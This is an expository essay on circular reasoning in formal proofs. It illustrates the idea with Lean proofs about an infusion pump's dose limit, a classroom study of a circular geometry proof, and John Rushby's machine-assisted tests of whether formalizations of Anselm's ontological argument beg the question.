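# Circular verification: formal proofs that assume the property they claim to establish

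## What a proof establishes and what it assumes

A formal proof is a chain of statements in an exact language. Each statement is either an assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Mathematicians use formal proofs to establish theorems, and engineers use them to argue that a chip, a program or a medical device will behave as intended. Because the rules are mechanical, a computer can check every step, but it cannot check whether there is good reason to believe the assumptions.

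Circular verification happens when one of a proof's assumptions already states the property that the proof claims to establish. Every step can be correct and the checker can accept the file, but the proof still gives a reader who doubted the property no reason to stop doubting it. Logicians have recognized this fault since antiquity and call it begging the question (*petitio principii*).

### A pump that must never give more than 10 units

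Consider a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. A nurse enters a request in whole units, the pump gives a dose, and no dose may be larger than 10 units. Two developers set out to prove this in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and which accepts a proof only when each step follows from what came before. One developer writes:

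```lean
opaque dose (request : Nat) : Nat

axiom dose_le_ten : ∀ request : Nat, dose request ≤ 10

theorem pump_safe (request : Nat) : dose request ≤ 10 :=
  dose_le_ten request
```

The `opaque` line introduces a function, `dose`, that takes a request and returns a dose, without revealing how it works. The request and the dose are both of type `Nat`, the whole numbers from 0 up. The `axiom` line declares that for every request (`∀` means "for every") the dose is at most 10. An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. The `theorem` line states the requirement. Its proof, which follows `:=`, is the axiom applied to the request.

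Lean lets a user assume the property to be proved as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference, in its chapter *Axioms*, requires only that an axiom be a well-formed statement, and warns that a proof that relies on one can be trusted only to the extent that the axiom is true and consistent with the others.

The other developer writes:

```lean
def dose (request : Nat) : Nat := min request 10

theorem pump_safe (request : Nat) : dose request ≤ 10 :=
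  Nat.min_le_right request 10
```

The `def` line is a definition: it fixes what the name `dose` means, in this case the smaller of the request and 10. A request for 7 units gives 7, and a request for 25 gives 10. The theorem is word for word the same as before. Its proof cites `Nat.min_le_right`, a theorem from Lean's library by which the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the second of them. The bound is now a derived result, which means that it comes from axioms, definitions and hypotheses by rules of inference. (A hypothesis is a condition inside a theorem's own statement. In "if the request is at most 10, the dose equals the request", the hypothesis is the part after "if", and whoever uses the theorem has to establish it first.)

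These are the axiom version and the clamp version of the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines an argument as valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument is sound when its premises are in fact true. Both pump proofs are valid. The axiom version may also be sound, if the pump on the ward happens to respect the limit, so neither term describes what is wrong with it.

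The clamp version also assumes that the pump's controller computes min(request, 10), which Lean does not check. But an engineer can check it by reading the controller's source code, without already believing the bound. The source code is therefore evidence for the premise that does not depend on the conclusion, and the axiom version provides no such evidence.

### If A, then C

A standard result of logic, the deduction theorem, makes the difference exact. Write Γ ⊢ C for "C is derivable from the statements in Γ". If C is derivable from Γ together with a further assumption A, then the implication "if A, then C" is derivable from Γ alone:

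Γ, A ⊢ C  implies  Γ ⊢ A → C

This holds in propositional logic, and in first-order logic when A has no free variables. The proof works by putting "if A, then" in front of every line in the derivation of C. The line A becomes "if A, then A", which needs no assumption. A line B that was a logical axiom or a member of Γ becomes "if A, then B", which follows from B. A line D that came from earlier lines E and "if E, then D" becomes "if A, then D", which follows from the rewritten versions of those two lines. The last line becomes "if A, then C", and A is no longer among the assumptions.

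A proof of C from A establishes "if A, then C", however the file displays its result. The clamp version establishes "if the controller computes min(request, 10), then no dose exceeds 10", which derives a claim about every dose the pump will ever give from a claim about one line of code. The axiom version establishes "if no dose exceeds 10, then no dose exceeds 10", which is true of any pump, including one that has given a dose of 400 units.

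### How doubt travels from assumptions to conclusion

Assumptions about a device are seldom certain. Say that the clamp version, as an argument about a real pump, rests on three: the source code computes min(request, 10), the compiled program does what the source code prescribes, and the motor delivers the amount that the program commands. Suppose, with invented figures, that they fail with probability 0.01, 0.005 and 0.01. Because the argument is valid, a dose above 10 can occur only if at least one of them has failed. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

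P(some dose exceeds 10) ≤ 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.025

and the conclusion is at least 0.975 probable. The sum does not require the failures to be independent of one another. If they were, all three assumptions would hold with probability 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.99, or about 0.9752, so independence would gain next to nothing here.

The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (one minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, a general rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to work by Patrick Suppes in 1966. The number of premises therefore matters, as Adams and Levine pointed out in 1975. With a hundred premises, each with probability 0.99, the uncertainties sum to 1, so the rule allows the conclusion to have probability 0.

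The axiom version has a single premise, which is the same statement as its conclusion. A reviewer who gives the premise a probability of 0.8 therefore gives the conclusion exactly 0.8, which is what the reviewer gave the bound before opening the file. Rewording the axiom changes nothing, because logically equivalent statements have the same probability. Adding a dozen well-tested premises doesn't help either if they would not yield the bound without the axiom. A refined form of the rule, due to Adams and Levine, weights each premise by how far the conclusion depends on it. The added premises get weight zero, so the guarantee stays at 0.8. This fits the account of the fault by the philosopher David Sanford, quoted in Lander University's *Introduction to Logic*, that an argument's main purpose is to raise reasonable confidence in its conclusion, which a question-begging argument never does.

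### Is every deduction circular?

An old objection is that the premises of any valid deduction already settle its conclusion, so perhaps the clamp version is as circular as the axiom version and its circularity is just harder to see. *Do Syllogisms Commit the Petitio Principii* (2014) finds this objection as far back as the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Its best-known form is in Mill's *A System of Logic*, and it applies to the syllogism "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal." Anyone who asserts that all men are mortal has already asserted it of Socrates, which is what the syllogism is supposed to prove.

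The force of this objection depends on how someone arrived at the general premise, as an encyclopaedia article on the website The Logic Museum points out. If "all men are mortal" summarises cases already investigated, the syllogism begs the question. If it expresses a necessary connection between being human and being mortal, it can apply to people nobody has investigated. The same is true of the pump example. If a technician had measured the dose for every request the keypad allows, "every dose is at most 10" would summarise those measurements, and deducing the dose limit for request 25 from it would add nothing. The clamp, however, also covers requests nobody has entered.

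A proof also helps because real readers do not see all the consequences of what they believe. A perfectly coherent reasoner would learn nothing from deduction, because their probabilities would satisfy the previous section's bound on probabilities before anyone wrote a proof. A human reviewer may give each of the three engineering assumptions a probability of at least 0.99, give the bound that follows from them only 0.6, and not notice the conflict. Once the proof exposes it, the reviewer has to raise the probability of the conclusion or lower the probability of at least one assumption. A circular proof cannot reveal such a conflict, because its assumption and conclusion are the same claim and so have a single probability.

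The fault lies in where a premise gets its support. Aristotle, in *Prior Analytics*, defined begging the question as proving something "not self-evident by means of itself". The definition rests on his view that demonstration proceeds from what is more certain and prior to what is less so. He held that a premise as uncertain as the conclusion demonstrates nothing, but that it begs the question only when the two are identical or convertible into each other. If nobody has read the controller's code, the clamp version has only the lesser fault of an uncertain premise, and reading the code repairs it.

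Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, argues that "A, therefore A" is deductively valid but lacks a "probative function", the capacity to move a doubter from premises that the doubter can accept on other grounds to a conclusion in doubt. In his standard example, Smith applies to a bank and his friend Jones will vouch for him. When the manager asks whether Jones can be trusted, Smith offers his own assurance, which makes the argument circular. In a variant where another source also vouches for one member of the circle, Walton thinks the argument does not seem to beg the question, though its diagram still contains a loop. Whether a premise has such outside support is mostly a question about evidence, and only some signs of it are visible in the logical form. The computer scientist John Rushby has tried to detect those signs by machine.

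Philosophers disagree about what makes a circular argument faulty. What Walton calls the epistemic hypothesis locates the fault in knowledge and belief. In Ritola's 2004 version, an argument is faulty when the arguer's belief in the premise depends on the arguer's reason to believe the conclusion. The dialectical hypothesis locates the fault in a dialogue where one party owes the other a proof, and Walton (1991) described the fallacy as a tactic for evading that burden. Charles Hamblin, who revived the dialectical approach in 1970, objected that beliefs are psychological and that nobody should have to determine an arguer's state of mind to assess an argument.

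The two can give different verdicts. Suppose the manufacturer has read the controller's code, while the regulator has seen only a brochure promising that no dose exceeds 10, and would believe the claim about the clamp only because of that promise. By Ritola's criterion, the manufacturer does not beg the question. But Archbishop Richard Whately's later definition, which Mill records, covers any premise that the audience would not admit "except as an inference from the conclusion", so by that definition the proof begs the question when presented to this regulator. *Pathological Circularity* concedes that all good arguments are weakly circular, but it too defines the fault by the audience, as an assumption that they cannot accept without further argument.

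In 1988, Kent Wilson rejected epistemic accounts altogether. According to Walton's reply, *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998), one of Wilson's reasons was that arguments do more than prove conclusions. Walton answers that removing doubt is still their central purpose. That answer seems sufficient for a safety proof, because nobody commissions one for any other purpose. The dispute between the epistemic and dialectical camps also matters less here than in philosophy, since both would have the manufacturer show the regulator the code.

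### Pupils who accepted a circular proof

The fault is not always obvious, even in a proof of eight lines. In *Que révèle l'activité de validation de démonstration circulaire*, Gautreau (2026) asked 55 French pupils aged 12 and 13 to judge, in four tasks, whether a written proof proved its claim. One proof was circular. Its claim was that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof takes a triangle ABC with AB = AC and draws a segment AO that halves the angle at A. It then lists three things as known: AB = AC, the two halves of the angle at A are equal, and angle ABO equals angle ACO. It infers that triangles ABO and ACO are equal because they have an equal side and equal angles at its ends, and from this it infers that angle ABO equals angle ACO.

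The third item on the list is the conclusion. A sound proof was easily available, since both small triangles share the side AO, and two sides and the angle between them would have been enough to show that the triangles are congruent.

Most of the paper follows one group, two girls and a boy with a trainee teacher. One girl noticed the circularity within the first minute and quickly convinced the boy. The other girl held out through 40 minutes of discussion, and her replies were rather good. When told that nobody needs to build a hammer if building it takes a hammer, she answered that you have still created something. When told that the proof might as well stop at the suspect line, she agreed and concluded that the lines after it were the faulty ones. Her classmate objected that the text did not give the angles as equal, but she insisted that they were. She also argued that if the proof may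 say that the triangle is isosceles, it may say that the angles are equal. The boy rejected the proof but proposed to fix it by writing "I think that" in front of the suspect line. In every group that Gautreau studied, the trainee teachers ended by laying down the rule that in mathematics you cannot use what you are proving.

Gautreau argues that such pupils recognise the last line of the proof as the conclusion but do not see the first line as a hypothesis, something the proof may assume because the claim begins with "if". Without that idea, every true statement about the triangle seems equally available to assume. An earlier analysis by Miyazaki and colleagues (2017) had blamed a weak grasp of modus ponens (from "if P, then Q" and P, infer Q) when a proof applies it twice, and had treated the linked steps as invalid. Gautreau disagrees, and the deduction theorem supports Gautreau's view.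 The reasoning is valid, but it proves "if a triangle is isosceles and its base angles are equal, then its base angles are equal", whereas the stated claim assumes only that the triangle is isosceles.

Gautreau calls the difficulty widespread but doesn't report how many of the 55 accepted the proof, and the close analysis covers three children, so there is little evidence of how common the difficulty is. The analysis does show why the objection "you assumed what you wanted to prove" may fail to persuade someone who already believes the assumption, as a development team reviewing its own product often does.

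Lean would have reported an error at the list of known facts because it included, without proof, the claim that angle ABO equals angle ACO. The author would then have had to prove the claim, declare it as an axiom or add it to the theorem as a hypothesis. A proof assistant makes such a premise explicit, but people must decide whether to object to it.

### Four places where a conclusion can hide

The most direct way to assume the property is to state it as an axiom, as with the pump's `dose_le_ten`. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so this form of circularity is also among the easiest to find.

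An equivalent restatement is harder to spot. For whole numbers, "every dose is below 11" is the same claim as "every dose is at most 10", so a developer could take the first as an axiom and derive the second by valid arithmetic. Whately's prose example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* repeats, is that unbounded freedom of speech benefits the state because it is highly conducive to the interests of the community that everyone enjoy unlimited liberty to express their sentiments. Equivalence alone is not a fault, and mathematicians value proofs that two very different-looking statements, such as the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma, are equivalent. A restatement begs the question when nobody has a reason to accept it without already accepting the conclusion.

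A conclusion can also sit in a hypothesis or a definition, where a list of axioms will not reveal it. With `dose` hidden as in the axiom version, the developer can write:

```lean
theorem pump_safe (limit : ∀ r : Nat, dose r ≤ 10) (request : Nat) :
    dose request ≤ 10 :=
  limit request
```

This proof uses no axiom. The bound is now a condition called `limit`, stated in the brackets after the theorem's name, where any reader can see that the theorem assumes it. Citing the theorem as "the pump is safe" is misleading if no one has established that condition.

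A definition can also assume the property to be proved. Walton borrows an example from a computing textbook by Abelson and Sussman. Mathematicians can define the square root of x as the number y such that y ≥ 0 and y² = x, but as a computer procedure this definition "only begs the question", since it gives almost no help in finding y. A developer could likewise define `dose` as "some number no greater than 10" and prove the bound immediately, but the proof would be about a function unconnected to any pump. The clamp definition avoids this problem because it describes a computation that an engineer can compare with the controller's code.

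Finally, a proof can assume its conclusion by starting from contradictory assumptions. Suppose one axiom states that the pump gives exactly the dose the nurse requests, and another states that no dose exceeds 10. If the nurse requests 25, the axioms imply that 25 ≤ 10. Every statement follows from a contradiction, because an argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and contradictory premises cannot all be true. The same two axioms therefore also prove that every dose exceeds 10. Such proofs are vacuous, and their assumptions contain the conclusion only in the sense that they imply every statement.

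The Lean Language Reference gives an example in which an axiom directly asserts falsehood, which lets Lean prove 2 = 5. A subtler example adds parametricity as an axiom. This useful principle implies that a function which works on lists of any type must treat all types alike. That contradicts Lean's standard axioms, which allow a function that returns an empty list when the elements are natural numbers and leaves every other list unchanged. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest, so the person who adds it must check this.

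All four differ from proving the wrong statement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists separately as *ignoratio elenchi*, or irrelevant conclusion. Its example is someone who answers the claim that Calgary is Canada's fastest-growing city with a sound argument that it is not the biggest. The clamp version could have the same problem, because it limits each dose to 10 units, but a patient who receives 10 units twelve times in an hour may still be harmed. That proof is not circular and its assumption has independent support, so the fault is in the choice of theorem.

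One can tell the two errors apart by supposing that all the assumptions are true and asking whether the pump then does what the hospital needs. If the error is a circular axiom, restatement, hypothesis or definition, the pump does what the hospital needs when that assumption is true of it, but the proof leaves open why anyone should accept the assumption. If the error is proving the wrong theorem, the patient may be in danger even when every assumption is true. The test can't be applied to contradictory assumptions, because no pump could satisfy them all.

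## Anselm's proof of God's existence, tested by machine for circular premises

In 1078 Anselm, a monk who later became Archbishop of Canterbury, wrote a proof of God's existence that takes up less than a page. It starts from the description "something than which nothing greater can be conceived". Even someone who denies that God exists understands these words, so the thing they describe exists at least in that person's mind. If it existed only there, we could conceive of it existing in reality too, which would be greater. We would then have conceived of something greater than the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived, which is a contradiction. Anselm concludes that it exists in reality, and he takes it to be God.

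Kant later named this the ontological argument, and philosophers have looked for the mistake in it ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, David Lewis concluded in 1970 that all ontological arguments are either invalid or question-begging. A proof checker can settle the first charge because it rejects invalid proofs. In *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, Rushby (2020) tried to make the second charge checkable by machine too.

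Rushby, who works at the research institute SRI International, checked Anselm's proof with PVS, a verification system that checks formal proofs, as Lean does, and that engineers mostly use on software and hardware designs. His interest in Anselm came partly from safety engineering. In *The Ontological Argument in PVS*, Rushby (2013) says people often ask how a formal verification differs from a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Part of his answer is that the verification shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The rest of the safety case has to show that the premises are credible and that the formal conclusion means what people take it to mean. Readers of Anselm's proof have to judge both of these things, as regulators do when they certify an aircraft.

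Source code supported the pump's clamp premise, but no observation could confirm or refute Anselm's premises about greatness and existence. A critic therefore has to look harder at the form of his argument.

### The argument in two axioms

The simplest version has a collection of beings, which includes everything anyone can conceive of, and a relation > between them, read as "greater than". Write R(x) for "x exists in reality". Write G(x) for "x is God", and define it as "nothing is greater than x":

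G(x) means ¬∃y (y > x)

(∃ means "there is" and ¬ means "not".) The argument has two axioms, which Rushby names ExUnd, for existence in the understanding, and Greater1:

ExUnd: ∃x G(x)

Greater1: ∀x (¬R(x) → ∃y (y > x))

ExUnd asserts that among the conceivable beings there is one than which nothing is greater. Greater1 asserts that whatever does not exist in reality has something greater than it. The conclusion is that some being is God and exists in reality:

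∃x (G(x) ∧ R(x))

The proof starts with a being g such that nothing is greater than g, as ExUnd allows. Suppose g does not exist in reality. By Greater1, something is then greater than g, which contradicts the choice of g. So g exists in reality.

PVS accepts this proof, and it can also print an axiom report, a list of every axiom on which a theorem depends. But an axiom report would only return the two axioms above, and neither looks like the conclusion. Greater1 looks different once we turn it around. "If not A, then B" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then A". The contrapositive of Greater1 is "if nothing is greater than x, then x exists in reality", and "nothing is greater than x" is the definition of G(x). Greater1 is therefore equivalent to

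∀x (G(x) → R(x))

or "whatever is God exists in reality". In this form, the argument assumes that there is a God among the conceivable beings and that any such being is real, and concludes that there is a real one. Few readers would find that persuasive. Rushby regards Greater1 as the same premise in disguise, though he allows another view, on which Anselm's wording gives a reason to believe the premise that the contrapositive lacks.

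### Deriving the premise from the conclusion

Rushby writes C for the conclusion, Q for the premise under suspicion and P for all the other premises. Q strictly begs the question if P proves that Q and C are equivalent:

P ⊢ C ↔ Q

In any valid argument, P and Q together yield C, so the test is whether P and C together also yield Q. The axiom version of the pump proof meets this test trivially, with nothing in P. The clamp version does not meet it, because a controller that never delivers any drug also keeps every dose within 10 units, so the bound does not imply that the controller computes min(request, 10).

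Rushby first applied the test to the reading in Oppenheimer and Zalta's *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument* (1991). The two philosophers take Anselm to be speaking of *that* than which nothing greater can be conceived, which is a single being. This phrase is a definite description, which makes sense only if exactly one thing fits it. ExUnd guarantees at least one. To rule out a second, they add trichotomy, the condition that of any two different beings at least one is greater than the other. If two different beings both had nothing greater than them, trichotomy would make one greater than the other, which is a contradiction. They conclude R(g), where g is the one being that fits the description.

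Greater1 now follows from the conclusion. If g exists in reality and x is any being that does not, then x and g are different, so by trichotomy x > g or g > x. Nothing is greater than g, so g > x. Every being that does not exist in reality therefore has something greater than it, which is Greater1. Pawel Garbacz seems to have been the first to notice this, in *Prover9's Simplifications Explained Away* (2012), and Rushby called it "rather shocking" when he confirmed it in PVS a year later. Anyone who is certain of the other premises must give Greater1 the same probability as the conclusion, just as a reviewer of the pump must with a reworded axiom.

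Garbacz's paper was mainly about another hidden assumption. As *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020) recounts, Oppenheimer and Zalta reported in 2011 that Prover9, an automated theorem prover, needed only one of their three premises to reach the conclusion. They took this for a simplification of Anselm's argument. Garbacz traced it to a name they had introduced for God, defined by the definite description. In ordinary first-order logic, every name refers to something. From X = X it follows that something is identical to X, so if X abbreviates "the present King of France", then France has a king. Oppenheimer and Zalta no longer needed the premise that a greatest being exists because the name already implied it. PVS prevents this by requiring a proof that exactly one thing fits a definite description before it treats the development as complete.

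### A premise that begs the question after a small addition

Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter, in *Formal Reconstructions of St. Anselm's Ontological Argument* (2015), hold that Anselm meant *something* than which nothing is greater, and did not assume that there is only one. They therefore dropped trichotomy, which leaves the two-axiom version above. Greater1 then no longer follows from the conclusion. If there were only two beings, one real and one not, and neither were greater than the other, both would count as God. The conclusion would be true because one of them is real, but Greater1 would be false because nothing is greater than the unreal one.

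Rushby objects that such cases arise only because the axioms place no condition at all on "greater than". He had PVS confirm that they hold even if the beings are the natural numbers, all of them exist in reality, and none is greater than any other. Every number is then God. (The slides for his 2017 talk, Rushby, in *Mechanically Assisted Examination of Begging the Question in Anselm's Ontological Argument*, pick 42.) Anselm surely didn't intend that. So Rushby adds a further premise, that a being which is God is greater than every other being:

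∀x ∀y (G(x) → (x > y ∨ x = y))

With this premise, if g is God and real, g is greater than every unreal being, so Greater1 follows from the conclusion again. Rushby's second test covers such cases. Q weakly begs the question if adding some modest premise P₂ makes it beg the question strictly:

P, P₂ ⊢ C ↔ Q

The addition must be modest because, in any valid argument, adding "if C, then Q" would let the premise Q be derived from the conclusion C. Someone could try this on the clamp version by adding "if no dose exceeds 10, then the controller computes min(request, 10)", but no engineer would grant that. Rushby accepts that only human judgment can decide whether an addition is plausible and innocuous.

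The premise that Rushby adds is more contestable than it looks. If two different beings were both God, it would make each greater than the other, but nothing is greater than either. The premise therefore implies that there is at most one God, an assumption that Eder and Ramharter had removed. Anselm was a monotheist and would have agreed with it. Still, Eder and Ramharter could reply that their Greater1 begs the question only after Rushby restores an assumption that their version omits.

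### A premise made to fit the gap

Eder and Ramharter were not satisfied with Greater1 either, because all it tells us about greatness is a contrived link to existence. They proposed two premises in its place:

Ex_re: ∃x R(x)

Greater2: ∀x ∀y ((R(x) ∧ ¬R(y)) → x > y)

Ex_re is the premise that something exists in reality, and Greater2 is the premise that anything real is greater than anything unreal. The proof hardly changes. ExUnd gives a being g, and Ex_re gives a real being r. If g were not real, r would be greater than g by Greater2, which is impossible.

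Walton discussed the same formulation in 1978 and found Greater2 implausibly strong, since it appears to make a speck of dust greater than Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore. But Greater2 is not strictly circular, because the greatest being's existence implies nothing about specks of dust, so the conclusion does not imply Greater2. Rushby relied on this in 2013 for his first formalization, which used the same two premises. He credits them essentially to the philosopher Jonathan Barnes and thought they protected the proof from the circularity that Garbacz had found, though he already remarked that his axioms came close to encoding the conclusion.

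By 2020 he was more suspicious. While building a proof with Greater2, Rushby noticed how exactly the premise matched what the prover still needed. One can see this by leaving Greater2 out. Give PVS the conclusion as its goal, supply ExUnd and Ex_re, let it name the two beings g and r, unfold the definition of God, and propose g as the being that is both God and real. All of this is routine. One statement then remains to prove:

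(R(r) ∧ ¬R(g)) → r > g

Replacing the names r and g with variables that range over all beings gives Greater2, symbol for symbol. PVS can make this generalization itself. Rushby's third test, indirect begging, applies to a premise that supplies exactly what a key step of the proof still lacks after routine moves.

He argues that the unfinished proof represents what a reader believes after taking in the other premises. If the missing premise is exactly what the proof needs to be complete, the reader could have predicted it, and could hardly believe it without already believing that the proof succeeds. He uses this argument to connect the test to the epistemic account of begging the question.

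The test's obvious weakness is that every premise a proof needs fills some gap, and with enough rearranging almost any premise can come last and fit exactly. Rushby therefore requires the steps before the last premise to be routine. He counts naming objects that exist according to a premise, simplifying "and", "or" and "not", and unfolding definitions as routine. He excludes any step that takes insight into which object a general statement should apply to. He found the choice of g rather than r obvious enough, but he adds that others may disagree, and his slides describe indirect begging as "not a smoking gun".

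Rushby later looked for a sharper criterion. Suppose premises P and Q together prove a conclusion C. Q would be most blatantly circular if it simply stated "if P, then C". Implying that statement is not enough to condemn Q, because the deduction theorem shows that every premise of a valid argument would then be condemned. Rushby suggests condemning Q only if the statement can be derived from it by rearranging "and", "or" and "not" and unfolding definitions. Greater1 comes close to this, as its contrapositive shows. Greater2 is a borderline case, because deriving "if anything is real, then whatever is God is real" from it also takes some trivial reasoning about which beings the premise applies to.

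Eder and Ramharter also have a richer version, which stays closer to Anselm's own reasoning. It assumes a class of greater-making properties. One being is greater than another when it has all the other's greater-making properties and at least one more. Rushby calls this treatment higher-order because its axioms quantify over properties as well as beings. The crucial axiom, Realization, states that for any set of greater-making properties, there is a conceivable being that has exactly those. The theorem's one hypothesis is that existence in reality is itself a greater-making property.

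The proof starts with the being g given by ExUnd and assumes that g is not real. A being with all of g's greater-making properties plus existence in reality would then be greater than g, which is impossible. This is nearly what Anselm wrote, but the proof also has to show that there is such a being to consider. Rushby arranged his PVS proof so that this requirement appeared as a separate obligation. Realization, applied to the right set of properties, meets exactly that obligation, so he classes it as indirectly begging the question. He also gives a reason to excuse it, which is that thinking of the right set is more than a routine step.

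A simpler complaint about Realization is that it makes ExUnd and Anselm's reasoning by contradiction unnecessary. Applied to the set of *all* greater-making properties, it provides a being that has every one of them. Nothing can be greater than this being, because a greater one would need a property that it lacks. If existence in reality is greater-making, this being also exists in reality, so Realization proves the theorem by itself. The strict test does not detect this, because the axiom is far stronger than the conclusion and does not follow from it.

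Richard Campbell, whose book *Rethinking Anselm's Arguments* (2018) defends the proof, rejects Realization as false because some greater-making properties may exclude one another. A perfectly just judge always gives the deserved punishment, while a perfectly merciful one may give less, so no being could be both. In Rushby's simplified version, Campbell assumes only that for anything unreal there is a conceivable being just like it but real. This assumption avoids the impossible combinations, but it is exactly the statement the proof lacked, and Rushby says it too begs the question indirectly.

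### The same proof for a perfect island

Rushby makes a separate objection that he considers more serious. Once Greater1 reads "whatever is God exists in reality", the proof never uses the definition of God. He instructed PVS not to expand the definition, and the proof still succeeded. G could therefore stand for anything. If it stands for "the most perfect island", the same steps prove that the most perfect island exists.

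Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier and a contemporary of Anselm, raised this objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm*, he imagined someone describing an island than which none greater can be conceived. Gaunilo would easily understand the words, but if the speaker then inferred that the island must exist, he would see that the reasoning was faulty.

In work after 2013, Rushby calls such a proof vacuous because the definition of God contributes nothing to the deduction. The vacuous proofs described earlier succeed for a different reason, which is that their assumptions contradict one another. The axioms of the formalization that Rushby checked in 2013 can all be true together. He showed this with an example in which the beings are the natural numbers, "greater" means "smaller", and the numbers below 4 exist in reality. The being than which nothing is greater is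 then the number 0.

It is less clear that this is a separate defect. Any valid argument stays valid when we change its subject matter, and the syllogism about Socrates works equally well for horses. But the charge does show where a defender has to supply a reason. If the deduction doesn't use the definition of God, the definition can matter only as a reason to believe that whatever is God exists in reality. Anselm's reason is that a real being would be greater than an imaginary one. The same can be said of islands, so the defender must find another difference between the two cases. One candidate, which Rushby mentions, is that there may be no perfect island even among the conceivable ones, since we can always add one more palm tree. On this reply, Greater1 still holds for islands but ExUnd fails.

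The charge does not apply to Oppenheimer and Zalta's version, where PVS requires a proof that exactly one being is God, and that proof has to use the definition.

### Objections to the tests

Eder and Ramharter reject the accusation of circularity on the familiar ground that the premises of every deduction already contain its conclusion. "Logic cannot pull a rabbit out of the hat", they write, so they find it odd to expect a proof of God's existence to do so. But they also hold that an argument can persuade only if a reader can accept the premises without already seeing that the conclusion follows, so the conclusion has to be hidden. Rushby builds on this concession. His tests show where the conclusion is hidden in the premises, and he considers it poorly hidden if a contrapositive and a definition are enough to reveal it.

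That reply answers them on their own terms, but how well a premise hides its conclusion is a poor standard for a proof that people mean to rely on. A conclusion can be well hidden in a premise that nobody has reason to believe, of which Realization is a fair example, while a premise that closely matches its conclusion can have good evidence behind it. Rushby's complaint that some premises look reverse-engineered has the same weakness. An engineer who needs to prove that no dose exceeds 10 may well choose min(request, 10) because it makes the proof easy, but the source code is still evidence that the controller contains this clamp. Anselm's defenders have nothing like source code to point to, so looking contrived counts for more against their premises. Rushby does not claim that any of the philosophers worked backwards, and he would excuse a premise that its author proposed for conceptual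 reasons.

Whether an argument begs the question depends on the criterion used. In 1978 the philosopher John Barker held that a valid argument begs the question exactly when one of its premises entails the conclusion on its own. By that criterion, arguing from "p" and "not q" to "p" begs the question, but arguing from "p or q" and "not q" to "p" does not. Rushby finds this distinction peculiar, because "p" and "p or q" are equivalent once we accept "not q", and both arguments beg the question by his strict test.

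Neither criterion is right about every case. Suppose a nurse saw a colleague put the pump's key in either the drawer or the cupboard, without seeing which. The key is not in the cupboard, so the nurse concludes that it is in the drawer. By Rushby's test, the premise that the key is in one of the two places strictly begs the question, although it rests on observation and the reasoning is good. Barker's criterion, as Rushby reports it, gets a different case wrong. If we state the clamp version with the single premise that the pump delivers min(request, 10), that premise entails the bound by itself, so by that criterion the argument begs the question even after an engineer has checked the pump.

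Rushby also set aside the diagrams that Walton recommends for exposing circles in informal arguments. Stated formally, the premises of Walton's bank example are that Smith and Jones vouch for each other and that anyone a trusted person vouches for is trusted. These premises do not imply that Smith is trusted, because they can all be true even if neither man is trusted. A proof checker would therefore reject the argument as invalid before anyone needed to consider whether it was circular.

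Rushby's sharpest dispute has been with Oppenheimer and Zalta, who produced the first formalization. Their *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II* (2022) responds to criticisms of their earlier work and defends a refined version of it. The paper was already circulating in 2020, and Rushby revised his own that September to answer it. As he quotes them, they object that begging the question traditionally applies to arguments, and that he wrongly applies it to premises. He answers that philosophers regularly single out a premise within an argument. Lewis, for instance, worried that one version of his third premise was circular. Rushby seems right about this, but it matters little because his tests always judge a premise relative to the conclusion and the other premises.

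Their second objection is stronger. They consider an argument with the premises "A if and only if B" and "B if and only if C" and the conclusion "C if and only if A", which they regard as free of circularity. If we add A as a third premise and conclude simply C, they say, Rushby would have to call the argument circular, although it is essentially the same. Rushby replies that he is at least consistent, because the first version is already circular by his strict test. Given that A and B are equivalent, "B if and only if C" amounts to "C if and only if A". But then an ordinary chain of equivalences, which mathematicians use all the time, also counts as circular. "I accept the charge," Rushby writes, if the complaint is that his definitions do not discriminate finely enough.

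In *Does the Ontological Argument Beg the Question?*, William Lane Craig (2010) answers a reader's related objection to a different proof, Alvin Plantinga's version, which uses the logic of possibility and necessity. It assumes that a maximally great being is possible, where such a being would have to exist in every possible world. In the standard system S5, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so the being exists. The reader had noticed that the conclusion also implies the premise, which makes the two equivalent. Craig replies that the equivalence only shows the argument to be valid. That reply is too quick, because validity requires only that the premise imply the conclusion, and the reader was objecting to the implication in the other direction. Craig makes a better point when he says that equivalent statements can differ in meaning, and that someone may find the possibility plausible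 before seeing what it implies. But on discovering the equivalence, that person can just as reasonably become less confident of the possibility as more confident that God exists. For Craig himself, the crucial question is whether the premise has independent warrant.

The strict test also flags premises that Rushby does not want to fault. In Eder and Ramharter's first version, the conclusion that some being is both God and real immediately implies ExUnd, the premise that some being is God. Given Greater1, ExUnd also implies the conclusion. ExUnd therefore strictly begs the question, as does Ex_re in the version with Greater2. Rushby thinks it unreasonable to fault ExUnd, since the proof needs it to supply the being that the conclusion is about. His defense is stronger for Oppenheimer and Zalta's version, where the conclusion has no meaning until someone has used ExUnd to show that "the greatest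 being" refers to something. He concedes that his definitions only identify candidates, and that people must decide which of them are at fault.

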